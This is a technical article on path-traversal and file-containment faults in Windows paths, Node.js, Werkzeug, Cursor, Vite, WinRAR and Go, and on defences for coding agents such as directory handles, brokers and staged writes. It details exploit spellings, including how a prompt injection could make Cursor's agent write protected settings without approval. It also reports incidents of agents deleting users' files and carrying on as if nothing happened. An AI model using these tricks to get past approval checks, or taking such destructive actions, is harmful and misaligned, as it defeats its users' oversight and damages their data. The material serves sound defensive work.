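Windows has more kinds of path than Unix because it has kept forms from several generations of Microsoft's operating systems. Denton, in *Win32 Paths*, sets them out in a short table. Apart from ordinary relative paths, they are:

- drive-absolute paths such as `D:\notes.txt`, which start at the root of drive D
- drive-relative paths such as `D:notes.txt`, which start at the current directory of drive D
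- rooted paths such as `\notes.txt`, which start at the root of the current drive
- network paths such as `\\server\share\notes.txt`, also known as UNC paths, which lead to a shared folder on a server
- device paths, which begin with `\\.\` or with `\\?\`, the prefix that helps users delete `nul` files

Drive-relative paths are the least predictable. Microsoft demonstrates this with a program that resolves `D:FY2018` to a full path several times. The result is `D:\FY2018` when drive D has no current directory set, and `D:\Docs\FY2018` when the program's current directory is `D:\Docs`. In a copy of the program started from a command prompt in `D:\FY2018`, the result is `D:\FY2018\FY2018`. A containment check on such a path is valid only while the current directory stays the same, and any thread in the program can change it.

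Suppose the workspace is `C:\work\a`. A check written for Unix might split names only at `/` and refuse any name that begins with `/` or has `..` as a component. The last column below shows whether this check would refuse each name.

| Form | Requested name | Node `path.join` | Node `path.resolve` | Does a Unix check refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative with `..` | `..\b\notes.txt` | `C:\work\b\notes.txt` | `C:\work\b\notes.txt` | Only if written with `/` |
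| Drive-absolute | `D:\notes.txt` | `C:\work\a\D:\notes.txt` | `D:\notes.txt` | No |
| Drive-relative | `D:notes.txt` | `C:\work\a\D:notes.txt` | `notes.txt` in drive D's current directory | No |
| Rooted | `\notes.txt` | `C:\work\a\notes.txt` | `C:\notes.txt` | Only if written with `/` |
| Network | `\\server\share\notes.txt` | `C:\work\a\server\share\notes.txt` | `\\server\share\notes.txt` | Only if written with `/` |
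| Device | `\\?\D:\notes.txt` | `C:\work\a\?\D:\notes.txt` | `\\?\D:\notes.txt` | Only if written with `/` |

With `path.join`, only the name containing `..` leads outside the workspace. Of the other results, Windows should reject `C:\work\a\D:\notes.txt`, because a folder name can't contain a colon. It would interpret `C:\work\a\D:notes.txt` as a data stream called `notes.txt` attached to a file called `D`, because a colon marks streams as well as drives.

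`path.resolve` turns every name in the table into a path outside the workspace. This is safe if the program then correctly checks the result against the workspace. Some programs call `path.relative` to get the relative path from the workspace to the result, and refuse the name if that path begins with `..`. But there is no relative path from drive C to drive D, so `path.relative` returns `D:\notes.txt` unchanged and the program accepts the name. The program must also refuse the name if `path.relative` returns an absolute path.

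A program needs to check untrusted network paths earlier than other paths, before canonicalising them. Canonicalising a network path makes Windows contact the server, and Windows may offer the user's login credentials in the process. This can do harm even if the program later refuses the path.

### A relative path that became absolute

The drive-name fault, CVE-2025-23084, was in `path.normalize`. The function removed `test/..` from `test/../C:/Windows` and returned `C:\Windows`. The original path is relative because it begins with an ordinary folder name, but the result is absolute.

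A program can try to keep file access inside the workspace by refusing absolute names, normalising the others, refusing any result that begins with `..`, and opening the remaining paths from inside the workspace. On Linux these steps stop every escape except one through a link, but on Windows the path `test/../C:/Windows` passed all of them.

`path.join` had the same weakness because it normalises its result. One of the tests added with the fix joins `./upload` to `/../C:/Windows`, where the `..` cancels `upload` and leaves only the path on drive C. Judging from the code, this required a relative base such as `./upload`. If the base is `C:\work\a`, the result starts with that drive letter, and a later one can't replace it. Programs that passed the full workspace path to `path.join` were therefore probably safe from this fault, unless they normalised the requested name and used the result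 on its own.

tniessen (2025), in *path*, repaired the function by putting `.\` in front of a result that could be mistaken for a drive path. `test/../C:/Windows` now becomes `.\C:\Windows`, which Windows can't treat as an absolute path. The function adds the prefix if a relative path turns into one that begins with a letter and a colon. It also adds it if the original path has a colon at the end or just before a slash, which covers names such as `test/../??/D:/Test`. (Windows uses `\??\` internally as a prefix for drives.)

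Node.js' *Tuesday, January 21, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) rates the fault as medium severity, and OSV's *CVE-2025-23084* (2025) gives it a CVSS 3.0 score of 5.6. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting node package* (2025) lists 18.20.6, 20.18.2, 22.13.1 and 23.6.1 as the fixed versions. Comments in the repaired code give a different CVE number, CVE-2024-36139, which could confuse anyone searching the source to check whether a copy of Node.js has the fix.

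### The device names that the fix missed

oblivionsage, in *CVE-2025-27210*, describes reading the January fix in May 2025 and wondering which other Windows names the module mishandled. The main example is `CON:../../../etc/passwd`.

Node.js splits this path at the slashes, so the first component is `CON:..`. The function that recognises drives accepts only a single letter before the colon, as in `C:`, so `path.normalize` treated `CON:..` as an ordinary folder name. The next `..` removed that folder name, and the device name with it, leaving a path that began with `..`. The January fix had no effect because it looked for a colon at the end of the path or before a slash, and the colon in `CON:..` comes before a dot.

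According to oblivionsage, the function returned `..\..\etc\passwd`. Working through the components gives `..\etc\passwd`, which has only one `..`, as does the corrected output in the same account.

That corrected output, `.\..\etc\passwd`, still goes as far up the directory tree as it did before the fix, because `.` stands for the current directory and the `..` after it leads to the parent. The account is wrong to say that the leading `.\` keeps the path in the current directory. The prefix only stops Windows from interpreting the start of the result as a drive or device. Normalisation can't do much more than this, because a relative path can legitimately start with `..` and `path.normalize` has no workspace to compare it with.

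The account also includes typical web server code that normalises a requested name, joins it to an upload folder and reads the file. A plain `../../notes.txt` would escape from that folder too, on any operating system, because the code never checks the resulting path. A device name helps an attacker mainly if the program checks the original name in a way that `CON:` defeats, such as by refusing names that begin with `..`. Even then, the attacker could use an ordinary folder name instead.

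The severity ratings of the two faults look reversed. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) rates the device-name fault high, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27210* (2025) gives it a CVSS version 3 score of 7.5. Judging from the published examples, the drive-name fault was more useful to an attacker, because it produced an absolute path with no `..` left, whereas the device-name examples produce paths that a simple check on the result would catch.

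HeroDevs' *CVE-2025-27210* lists 20.19.4, 22.17.1 and 24.4.1 as the fixed versions. Versions 18 and 23 received the January fix but not this one, because the project had stopped supporting them by July. Products that include their own copy of Node.js need separate updates. For instance, Rapid7's *CVE-2025-27210* (2025) lists new versions of Splunk Enterprise, a log analysis program, in an entry dated 30 July 2026. Code editors built on Electron, such as Cursor, also contain a copy of Node.js, so updating Node.js on the machine doesn't update the editor's copy.

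### Three fixes to Werkzeug's safe_join

After the Node.js report, oblivionsage looked for the same gap in other projects and found it in Werkzeug, the Python library that the Flask web framework is built on. Werkzeug's `safe_join` function joins a requested name to a folder. Unlike AGiXT's function of the same name, it checked for absolute paths and `..`, but it didn't check for device names.

In *CVE-2025-66221*, oblivionsage explains that a request for a file called `CON` made the server open the console and wait for somebody to type. Enough of these requests could occupy every worker process and stop the site from responding, though they didn't let anyone read or write outside the folder. Werkzeug's developers needed three releases to fix the flaw.

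| Name that got through | Why `safe_join` accepted it | CVE | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CON` | It had no list of device names | CVE-2025-66221 | 3.1.4 |
| `CON.txt.html`, or `CON` followed by a space | It removed only one extension and no spaces | CVE-2026-21860 | 3.1.5 |
| `example/NUL` | It missed a device name that followed a folder name | CVE-2026-27199 | 3.1.6 |

Version 3.1.4 removed the extension with Python's `splitext` and looked up the remainder in a list. This works for `CON.txt`, but `splitext` removes only the last extension, so `CON.txt.html` became `CON.txt`, which wasn't on the list. The list was also incomplete, according to OSV's *GHSA-87hc-h4r5-73f7* (2026).

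OSV's *CVE-2026-27199* attributes the last gap to `safe_join` accepting paths with several components. This could happen because the code in 3.1.4 compared the whole of `example/NUL` with the list, although only the last component, `NUL`, is a device name.

Whether a server is affected depends on its version of Windows, because Windows 11 no longer treats `C:\uploads\CON` as the console. It still reserves `NUL` there, but reading from `NUL` normally returns end-of-file at once, so `NUL` is less likely than `CON` to make a server hang.

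### Different spellings of one file

In an example from Microsoft, a program opens the same 22-byte file, `c:\temp\test-file.txt`, under six different names. They include `\\.\c:\temp\test-file.txt` and `\\LOCALHOST\c$\temp\test-file.txt`, which reaches the user's own disk as if it were on a network.

Windows also ignores differences in letter case, so `Notes.txt` and `NOTES.TXT` are normally the same file. It usually removes dots and spaces from the end of a name, so `notes.txt.` also refers to `notes.txt`. The `\\?\` prefix prevents this trimming, and Node.js generally adds the prefix automatically when it opens a file. Two programs on the same machine can therefore open different files when given the name `notes.txt.`.

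The danger of a second spelling depends on what a program does when it finds no match. A containment check rejects any path that it can't match to the workspace. If the check is case-sensitive, it may reject `c:\Work\A\notes.txt`, which annoys the user but does no damage. A rule that protects particular files instead allows any path that doesn't match its list, so an attacker only needs a spelling that isn't matched by the list but still opens the protected file.

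### Cursor's protected settings files

Coding agents need rules of this kind for the dangerous files inside the workspace. Cursor asked for approval before its agent changed certain settings files, including the tool-server settings in `.cursor/mcp.json`. Brett Gustafson of the security company Lakera found that the check was case-sensitive, so the agent could write to `.cUrSoR/mcp.json` without approval.

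Windows and macOS ignore letter case in file names by default, so on those systems the write changed the real settings file. Cursor then loaded the new settings, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to run commands. Adding a redundant `./` to the path, as in `.cursor/./mcp.json`, had the same effect.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) lists Cursor versions up to 1.6.23 as affected and gives a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1. Version 1.7 normalised paths and ignored letter case when comparing them. GCVE (2025) describes a similar fault in Cursor's command-line agent, which keeps its permissions in `.cursor/cli.json`. As of 3 October 2025, Cursor had fixed this second fault in its code but had not released the fix.

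The fix in version 1.7 did not cover every spelling. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-64107 Detail*, Cursor detected redundant path steps written with forward slashes but not with backslashes. Versions up to 1.7.52 could therefore overwrite protected files on Windows without approval.

Another fault, CVE-2025-64108, involved NTFS features that Wiz's *CVE-2025-64108* identifies as short names and data streams. Short names date from when a file name could have at most eight characters and a three-character extension. Windows can still create one for each file with a longer name, so a program may also be able to open `project_settings.json` as `PROJEC~1.JSO`. With streams, a program can refer to the main contents of `notes.txt` as `notes.txt::$DATA`. A text comparison doesn't match either pair of names, even if it ignores letter case and handles both kinds of slash.

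INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) gives this fault a score of 8.8 and lists version 2.0 as the fix. Version 2.0 also fixed the backslash fault. Users who had updated to 1.7 because of the letter-case fault had to update again about a month later.

### A trailing backslash in Vite

Vite, a Node.js tool for building websites, had a similar fault in its development server, which developers use to preview a site. The server refuses to send files that match certain patterns, including the secrets file `.env`. OSV's *GHSA-93m4-6634-74q7* (2025) explains that on Windows a request for `/.env\` bypassed this check and returned the file.

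According to the advisory, the cause is that Node's `fs.readFile` opens `/foo.png` when given `/foo.png/`. This is probably because, on Windows, Node.js resolves a path before opening the file, which removes a trailing slash. On Linux, a backslash is an ordinary character in a file name, so the server would look for a different file and not find it.

The fault, CVE-2025-62522, only let people read files, and only if the developer had made the server available to the network. Its CVSS 4.0 score is 6.0, and Vite versions 5.4.21, 6.4.1, 7.0.8 and 7.1.11 fix it. The affected ranges begin with late updates to older versions, such as 2.9.18, 3.2.9 and 4.5.3, which suggests Vite's developers introduced the fault in a change they copied to several older versions, perhaps as part of an earlier fix.

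### Checking a name on Windows

An agent rarely has a good reason to use a data stream or a name ending in a space. It is simpler to refuse such names than to work out what each one means. A check could begin like this:

```
check(requested):
    path = requested, with every / changed to \
    if path begins with \\:
        refuse

    rest = path
    if path begins with a letter, a colon and \:
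        rest = path without those three characters
    if rest contains a colon:
        refuse

    for each component of rest, except . and ..:
        if it ends in a dot or a space, or is a device name:
            refuse

    continue with the containment check
```

The test for `\\` rejects network and device paths before Windows can contact a server. The test for a colon rejects drive-relative paths and streams but accepts full paths such as `C:\work\a\notes.txt`, which models often write. If the workspace is on a network drive, the program needs an exception for that server and folder.

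The containment check and the rule on protected files have to handle letter case and short names. Node's ordinary `realpath` follows links but doesn't correct letter case. The variant `realpath.native` gets the stored name from Windows, so it can replace `.cUrSoR` with `.cursor` and a short name with the long one, but only for files and folders that already exist. If a project has no `.cursor` folder, an agent can create one called `.cUrSoR`, and Cursor will later find it under the usual name. The rule on protected files therefore has to ignore letter case even after canonicalisation.

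### Data streams in a WinRAR archive

Attackers have used data streams in practice. On 18 July 2025 the security company ESET found a RAR archive that exploited a then unknown fault in WinRAR, a widely used Windows archive program. The fault, CVE-2025-8088, is a form of archive slip in which the dangerous path belongs to a data stream instead of an ordinary entry.

RAR archives can store a file's data streams along with its contents. In WinRAR, the attackers' archive appeared to contain a single harmless document, such as a job applicant's CV, but the document also had hidden streams whose paths contained `..` steps. When the victim opened the document, WinRAR also unpacked the streams and wrote them to other folders. One stream was a shortcut, written to the Windows Startup folder, that ran a malicious program the next time the victim logged in.

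The attackers didn't know how many `..` steps they needed, because that depended on where each victim unpacked the archive, so they included many copies of the stream with different numbers of steps. The copies with the wrong number made WinRAR display warnings about invalid paths. ESET suspects that the attackers added more streams with meaningless paths so that victims would have to scroll down the list of warnings to see the suspicious ones.

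ESET attributes the attacks to RomCom, a Russia-aligned group that emailed the archives to companies in Europe and Canada between 18 and 21 July. None of the targets ESET could observe were compromised. A second group began exploiting the vulnerability a few days after RomCom did. ESET notified WinRAR's developer on 24 July. The developer produced a test version with a fix the same day and released version 7.13 on 30 July.

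The attacks continued after the fix. MITRE's *Path traversal vulnerability in WinRAR* records that CISA added the fault to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 12 August. In January 2026 Google reported that criminals and government-backed groups linked to Russia and China were still using it, according to The Hacker News (2026). SecurityWeek lists military units in Ukraine, hotels and travel companies, and online banking customers in Brazil among the targets.

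None of these reports involves an AI agent, but an agent that unpacks a RAR file on Windows may depend on the same code. ESET warns that programs using the Windows library `UnRAR.dll` or its source code are also affected until their developers update that dependency. Checking the names in the archive's ordinary file list before extraction would probably not have helped, because that list contained only the harmless document. The extractor has to apply its containment check to every path it writes to, including stream paths.

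## Opening files from a directory handle instead of checking the name

The containment checks in the earlier cases all work on names. The program checks whether a path leads somewhere allowed, then passes a path to the kernel, which looks it up again from the beginning. If something on the disk changes between the two lookups, the program can open a file it never checked. It can avoid this by keeping directories open and opening files through their handles instead of by path.

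### The check-to-use race

Suppose Sam's agent asks to write `reports/q1.txt`. The software canonicalises the path, gets `/work/a/reports/q1.txt` and approves it. Before the software opens the file, another process renames `reports` and puts a symbolic link to `/home/sam` in its place. The kernel follows the link, and the text ends up in `/home/sam/q1.txt`, even though the path was safe when the software checked it.

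*Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) demonstrates the fault with a few lines of code that look safe because they resolve all links and test the result before opening it. It also describes a race that needs no link. The name `x/y/../../notes.txt` normally leads to `/work/a/notes.txt`. But if another process moves `y` up into `/work/a` while the kernel is inside it, the two `..` steps lead to `/work`, and the program opens `/work/notes.txt`.

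The race requires a process that changes the workspace while the agent's software is handling a request. Neil considers validating the name enough if attackers can supply names but can't modify the disk directly. Coding agents rarely meet that condition, because they start build scripts and development servers that may keep running. Commey points out that a compromised agent can also deliberately ask to run a program that leaves such a process behind.

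### Walking from a directory handle

When a program opens a directory, the kernel returns a directory handle, which on Unix-like systems is a small number. The handle keeps referring to the original directory even if someone renames it and puts a link in its old place.

The system call `openat` takes a directory handle and a path, and starts the lookup at that directory. This alone doesn't confine the lookup to the directory. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* explains that the kernel ignores the handle if the path is absolute, and that a relative path can still leave the directory through `..` or a symbolic link. The `O_NOFOLLOW` flag makes the call fail at a symbolic link, but only if the link is the last component of the path.

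The program can pass `openat` one path component at a time with the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag. The flag rejects a symbolic link only in the last component, so opening each component separately extends the check to the whole path. To write `reports/q1.txt`, the program opens `reports` from the workspace handle and then creates the file from the `reports` handle. If an attacker swaps `reports` for a link before the first call, that call fails. A later swap has no effect because the program already holds a handle to the real directory.

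A handle also keeps referring to the same directory after the directory moves. If a process moved `reports` out of the workspace after the handle was opened but before the new file was created, the file would be created outside the workspace. However, a process able to do that could already write outside the workspace.

Refusing every link would break projects that use links legitimately, so the program can canonicalise the name first and use the real location for its rules and its approval dialog. It then walks to that location and refuses any link on the way. A canonical path contains no links, so if the program finds one, part of the path has changed since the check.

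An attacker could also replace one ordinary file with another, which the walk wouldn't detect. To catch this, the program can record the file's inode number during the check and compare it with the inode number of the file it reaches.

To write a file, the program can create a temporary file and rename it, as the MCP Filesystem server now does. The program should create the temporary file in the directory it has reached and rename it with `renameat`, which also takes directory handles.

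### A write routine

In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
workspace = open the workspace directory, once, at start-up

write(requested, text):
    target = validate(requested)
    folders, name = target relative to the workspace,
            split into its directories and its last component

    dir = workspace
    for each folder in folders:
        dir = openat(dir, folder), directories only, no links
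        if that fails:
            refuse

    if the entry called name in dir is not the one validate found:
        refuse
    temp = openat(dir, a random name), new files only
    write text to temp
    rename temp to name, both within dir
```

Here `validate` is the repaired function from the MCP Filesystem server, which compares paths component by component. It must now also return the target's inode number, or report that the file doesn't exist yet.

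A short interval remains between the comparison and the rename. An attacker who changes the entry in that interval can make the program replace the wrong file, but that file is in the same directory and has the same name, so the write can no longer end up in Sam's home directory.

A production version would also copy the old file's permissions to the new one, delete the temporary file after an error, and create missing folders one at a time, each from its parent's handle.

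### openat2 on Linux

Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, a system call that walks the path inside the kernel. It takes a directory handle, a path of any length, and flags that restrict how the kernel resolves every component. The table shows where three requests lead when the handle refers to `/work/a` and `docs` is a link to `/home/sam`.

| Flag | `../b/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `docs/notes.txt` |
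|---|---|---|---|
| None | `/work/b/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | `/work/b/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | Refused |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `/work/a/b/notes.txt` | `/work/a/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/work/a/home/sam/notes.txt` |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the natural choice for an agent's file tools. The call fails if the lookup leaves the directory at any point, though relative links that stay inside still work. It rejects every absolute link, even one that points back into the workspace.

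`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the directory as the root of the file system for that one call. A path that would have escaped then leads to a different place inside the directory, where the file may not exist. This suits a program such as `docker cp`, which has to interpret a container's links as the container would. For an agent, an error is better, because a write to an unexpected place inside the workspace could go unnoticed.

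The `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag blocks paths that cross into another mounted file system. The `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` flag blocks the special links in `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes. Some of these links lead straight to an open file, possibly outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but Linux man-pages recommends also setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` because that may change.

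The kernel also checks for the race with moved directories. If it can't confirm that a `..` step stayed inside the starting directory, the call fails with `EAGAIN`, and the program can retry.

`openat2` only opens and creates files. To replace a file safely, a program can use `openat2` to open the parent directory, then use that handle to create a temporary file and rename it over the original. glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, has no function for `openat2`, so programs have to invoke the system call by number, which has probably slowed adoption.

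FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had a similar flag earlier, but a bug made it ineffective as protection. FreeBSD 13 replaced that flag with one that works like `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

### Go's os.Root

Most developers will want a library that does this for them. Go's standard library has included one since version 1.24, released in early 2025. A program calls `os.OpenRoot` on a directory and gets a `Root`, whose methods take names relative to that directory. On Unix-like systems, `Root` uses the `openat` family of calls. It follows relative symbolic links that stay inside the directory and returns an error for any path that leads outside it.

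The first version could open, create and delete files but not rename them. The current code has a `Rename` method, so a program can write to a temporary file and move it into place. It also has a `WriteFile` method, which appears from the code to empty the existing file and write into it, so if that file is a hard link to a file outside the directory, the outside file changes too. An agent's software should therefore prefer a temporary file and `Rename`.

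According to the source code comments (Go, 2024), `Root` doesn't prevent crossing into another mounted file system or opening device files or special files in `/proc`. `Root` can also create a symbolic link that points outside the directory, although it won't follow that link later. On Windows, it refuses reserved device names.

JavaScript is the least protected platform. Go programs can run on Node.js, but Node's file functions don't include `openat`. `Root` therefore has to check a path and then open it, and Neil says it is vulnerable to races there. Without `openat`, the developers of OpenClaw, LibreChat and the MCP Filesystem server can't write the routine above with Node's own functions. They would need an add-on in another language or a small helper program.

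Even this library needed three repairs in 2026, each for a step that went back to a name or followed a link after all.

In February, Go's developers fixed a fault in listing directories. Go's *os* (2026) explains that after opening a directory through a `Root`, the library looked up each file's details by path. If an attacker replaced the directory with a link in the meantime, the details came from files outside the root. According to Go (2026), this exposed only metadata, such as a file's size and date, and didn't let anyone read or write the files.

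The April fault was in `Root.Chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) attributes it to a Linux system call that silently ignores the flag for not following links. `Root.Chmod` checks the target first, so the attacker had to replace the target with a link just after the check. NVD's *CVE-2026-32282* (2026) lists 1.25.9 and 1.26.2 as the fixed versions.

The July fault, CVE-2026-39822, didn't depend on a race. If `docs` was a link to a place outside the root, `Root` refused to open `docs` but opened `docs/`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* explains that `O_NOFOLLOW` doesn't stop the kernel from following a link when the name ends in a slash. Such a name has to refer to a directory, so the fault probably first gave a program an open directory outside the root, through which it might then reach files. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 1.25.12,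 1.26.5 and the second release candidate of 1.27.0.

Anyone who writes the path walk by hand can make the same mistake, so the code has to strip every slash from a component before passing it to `openat`.

### cap-std, macOS and Windows

The Rust library `cap-std` has a `Dir` type that does much the same as Go's `Root`. The library runs on Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. `Dir` doesn't allow opening a name that leads outside the directory through `..` or a link, or creating a link to an absolute path. On Linux 5.6 and later, it usually opens a file with a single `openat2` call. Elsewhere it opens each component of the path separately.

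`cap-std` protects only the code that uses it. Its author, sunfishcode, notes that the library can't stop other code in the same program from opening files by path in the ordinary way. It defends against malicious names and malicious changes to the disk while the program runs, but isn't meant to confine untrusted code.

A directory handle does not block reserved Windows device names, so `cap-std` has to keep a correct list of them. The library once blocked `COM1` but not `COM¹`, so an untrusted path could reach a device connected to the computer (NVD, *CVE-2024-51756*, 2024). Version 3.4.1 fixed this in 2024.

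On macOS, a program can add flags to the ordinary `open` and `openat` calls. The manual page *OPEN(2)* describes three that matter here:

- `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` fails if any component is a symbolic link
- `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` fails if the lookup leaves the directory that the handle refers to
- `O_UNIQUE` fails if the file has more than one hard link

None of the `openat2` flags does what `O_UNIQUE` does. A Linux program has to open the file and then look at its link count.

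On Windows, the usual Win32 function for opening files takes a path but no directory handle. `NtCreateFile`, in the NT layer below it, accepts a directory handle in a field called `RootDirectory` and, according to Microsoft, treats the file name as relative to that directory. Go builds its Windows version of `openat` on this function. Go's version can set an option that makes the call fail at a reparse point, the Windows mechanism behind symbolic links. On Windows, an open `Root` also prevents other programs from renaming or deleting its directory, whereas on Unix-like systems the handle still refers to the directory after it is moved.

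Most application developers will not want to call `NtCreateFile` themselves. Go's `Root` or Rust's `Dir` is the practical way for them to get the same protection on several operating systems.

### A tested design for agents

In October 2026, Commey published a prototype that applies these techniques to a coding agent. The agent's process runs in a macOS sandbox and can't open even the files in its workspace. It sends each request to a broker, a separate trusted program that handles all file access.

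The broker follows the links in the requested path and appends any components that don't exist yet. It refuses the request if the result is outside the workspace. It then applies its rules to the resolved path, ignoring letter case, and records the file's device and inode numbers. It walks to the file from the workspace handle with `openat`, refusing links. After opening a file for reading, it compares the inode with the one it recorded. It uses a temporary file and `renameat` for writes.

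A second defence against races is that programs the broker starts can't create further processes, so they can't leave any running when the broker handles the next request.

Commey tested both defences with a leftover process that swapped a directory for a link. The swap worked in all 10 trials with both defences removed, but never with either one in place. An earlier version of the prototype was vulnerable to the same swap because it opened the canonical path as a single string, and `O_NOFOLLOW` applied only to the last component.

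The main evaluation compared the prototype with two simpler arrangements. One was an allow-list of permitted tools, paths and commands. The other added a sandbox, modelled on those in current products, around the commands the agent runs.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 | File-system attacks that succeeded, out of 15 | Benign operations completed, out of 46 | Workflows completed, out of 7 |
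|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 66 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Allow-list and command sandbox | 56 | 7 | 46 | 7 |
| Prototype | 2 | 0 | 43 | 4 |

The prototype blocked 58 of the 72 failed attacks outright and held the other 14 for a person to review. Five of those 14 were attacks on the file system, so part of the result depends on a reviewer making the right decision. The benign operations produced eight approval prompts.

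The prototype completed four of the seven workflows, which is a poor result for a tool that people would use every day, but none of the three failures came from opening files by handle. They happened because the prototype doesn't let programs start other programs, protects the files of Python virtual environments, and doesn't support one common form of Git commit.

Commey also removed the defences one at a time. Without the walk from the handle, no additional attack succeeded, because the ban on new processes also stopped the race that the walk prevents. When the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, five more attacks succeeded. So in this set of attacks, finding out which file a name refers to mattered more than closing the race. The walk would matter more for an agent whose commands can leave processes running.

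The median delay for a request that does no work was 4.0 milliseconds. About 3.6 milliseconds of this was authentication, which includes saving a record of each request to disk. Writing a 4-kilobyte file took 7.1 milliseconds through the broker and 4.0 without it. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

The results come from Commey's prototype on macOS, tested on one small Python project. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defences, and sent the requests from scripts rather than from a real agent. The command sandbox in the comparison approximates those in commercial products, so the figure of 56 is weak evidence about any particular one. Linux would need a different command sandbox, which Commey hasn't built.

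### What a handle can't fix

The walk can't detect a hard link to an outside file. The rename protects that file from writes, but not from reads. Commey's broker asks for approval before reading any file with more than one link, and won't start a program while the workspace contains such a file. These checks also block harmless cases, such as a repository cloned from elsewhere on the same disk, because Git uses hard links in the clone to save space.

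Mount points cause a similar problem. On Linux, a bind mount makes a directory appear in a second place, and if that place is in the workspace, path lookup will enter it without following a symbolic link. Creating a bind mount normally requires administrator rights, so Neil excludes bind mounts from the threats that `Root` defends against. But operators often mount extra directories into an agent's container, as in the OpenClaw fault where the patch tool could write to them. The `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag prevents path lookup from entering such a directory. Linux man-pages recommends making the flag optional, because bind mounts are common and always blocking them can break working systems.

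A more serious gap is that most programs accept only a path. If an agent runs a compiler or a formatter on `src/main.py`, that program looks up the path itself, and the agent's software can't control how. Commey's broker also uses paths to start programs and set their working directory. For these programs, and above all for the shell, the restriction has to come from the operating system.

The user's own editor can also change the workspace while the agent is working. The broker handles one request at a time and prevents leftover processes, but it can't stop programs it didn't start. Commey doesn't claim to protect against them.

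Finally, a directory handle doesn't prevent harmful writes inside the workspace, such as changes to the editor's task file. Commey's command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another tool to run later, whereas the prototype blocked three and held five for review. The prototype used rules about particular files, which somebody has to extend whenever a new tool starts running files from a project. No rule can cover a `Makefile` or a test that the agent has a good reason to edit and the developer will run next, so someone has to read those changes.

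### Containers and operating-system sandboxes

A container limits the damage from a bad path by leaving files out. If Sam's home directory isn't mounted in the container, no name or link inside it can reach that directory. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own file access, and Seatbelt, its macOS counterpart, leave the files in place but make the kernel refuse to open them. The kernel applies the restriction during its own lookup, so swapping in a link at the last moment doesn't get around it. According to Commey, Seatbelt matches its rules against resolved paths, though a hard link can still evade them.

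These tools are less flexible than agents need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that Docker and Bubblewrap, another Linux sandbox, fix the set of visible files at launch. A running process can add Landlock restrictions but can't remove them. Commey adds that Landlock grants access to whole directories and can't exclude a single file, such as `.env`, from a directory it allows.

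When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the agent usually asks to run the command again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards of six agents. Three had a sandbox that users had to turn on, two had one that was on by default with this fallback, and OpenCode had none.

### What goes wrong in practice

Zhong and colleagues first released their study in April 2026. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 158 described actual harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness.

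Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project directory. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was unrecoverable. Most of the agents whose reaction was recorded continued as if nothing had happened.

Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action without anyone misleading it. For example, an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands `~` to that directory's path. In 77 reports, the agent's software restricted its file tools but still allowed the same operation through the shell.

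The percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm, because people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one and may never notice a quiet theft. Even so, the reports show that a perfect containment check would have stopped some writes outside the project. It wouldn't have stopped writes made through the shell, or prevented agents from overwriting and deleting files inside the project.

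### Staged writes

Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes back until the user has seen them. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that sits on top of the user's ordinary one. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the change as if it were real. At the end of the session the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.

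Staging makes a misleading name much less dangerous, because YoloFS covers the whole disk and records which files actually changed. If `docs` is a link to Sam's home directory and the agent writes to `docs/notes.txt`, the review should list a change to `/home/sam/notes.txt`. This applies to shell commands and build scripts as well as the agent's file tools.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as a code formatter, secretly damaged the project. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they were still staged, so a user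 could have rejected them.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. YoloFS added little delay to ordinary work, though it took 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files after a Linux kernel build.

The projects in the 11 tasks had at most 41 lines of code, which makes unexpected changes easy to spot. A script answered the permission prompts, so the study didn't test how well people review a long list of changes. In the three cases that the agent missed, it considered the damage a normal part of installing or deploying software, and a hurried user might think the same.

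Discarding an agent's staged changes doesn't make an SSH key secret again once the agent has read it, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule for that path.

Staged writes also help with files that are dangerous inside the workspace. An editor running outside YoloFS reads only the original files, so it can't run a new `.vscode/tasks.json` until the user commits it. Committing the file removes this protection, so the user has to recognise the danger during the review.
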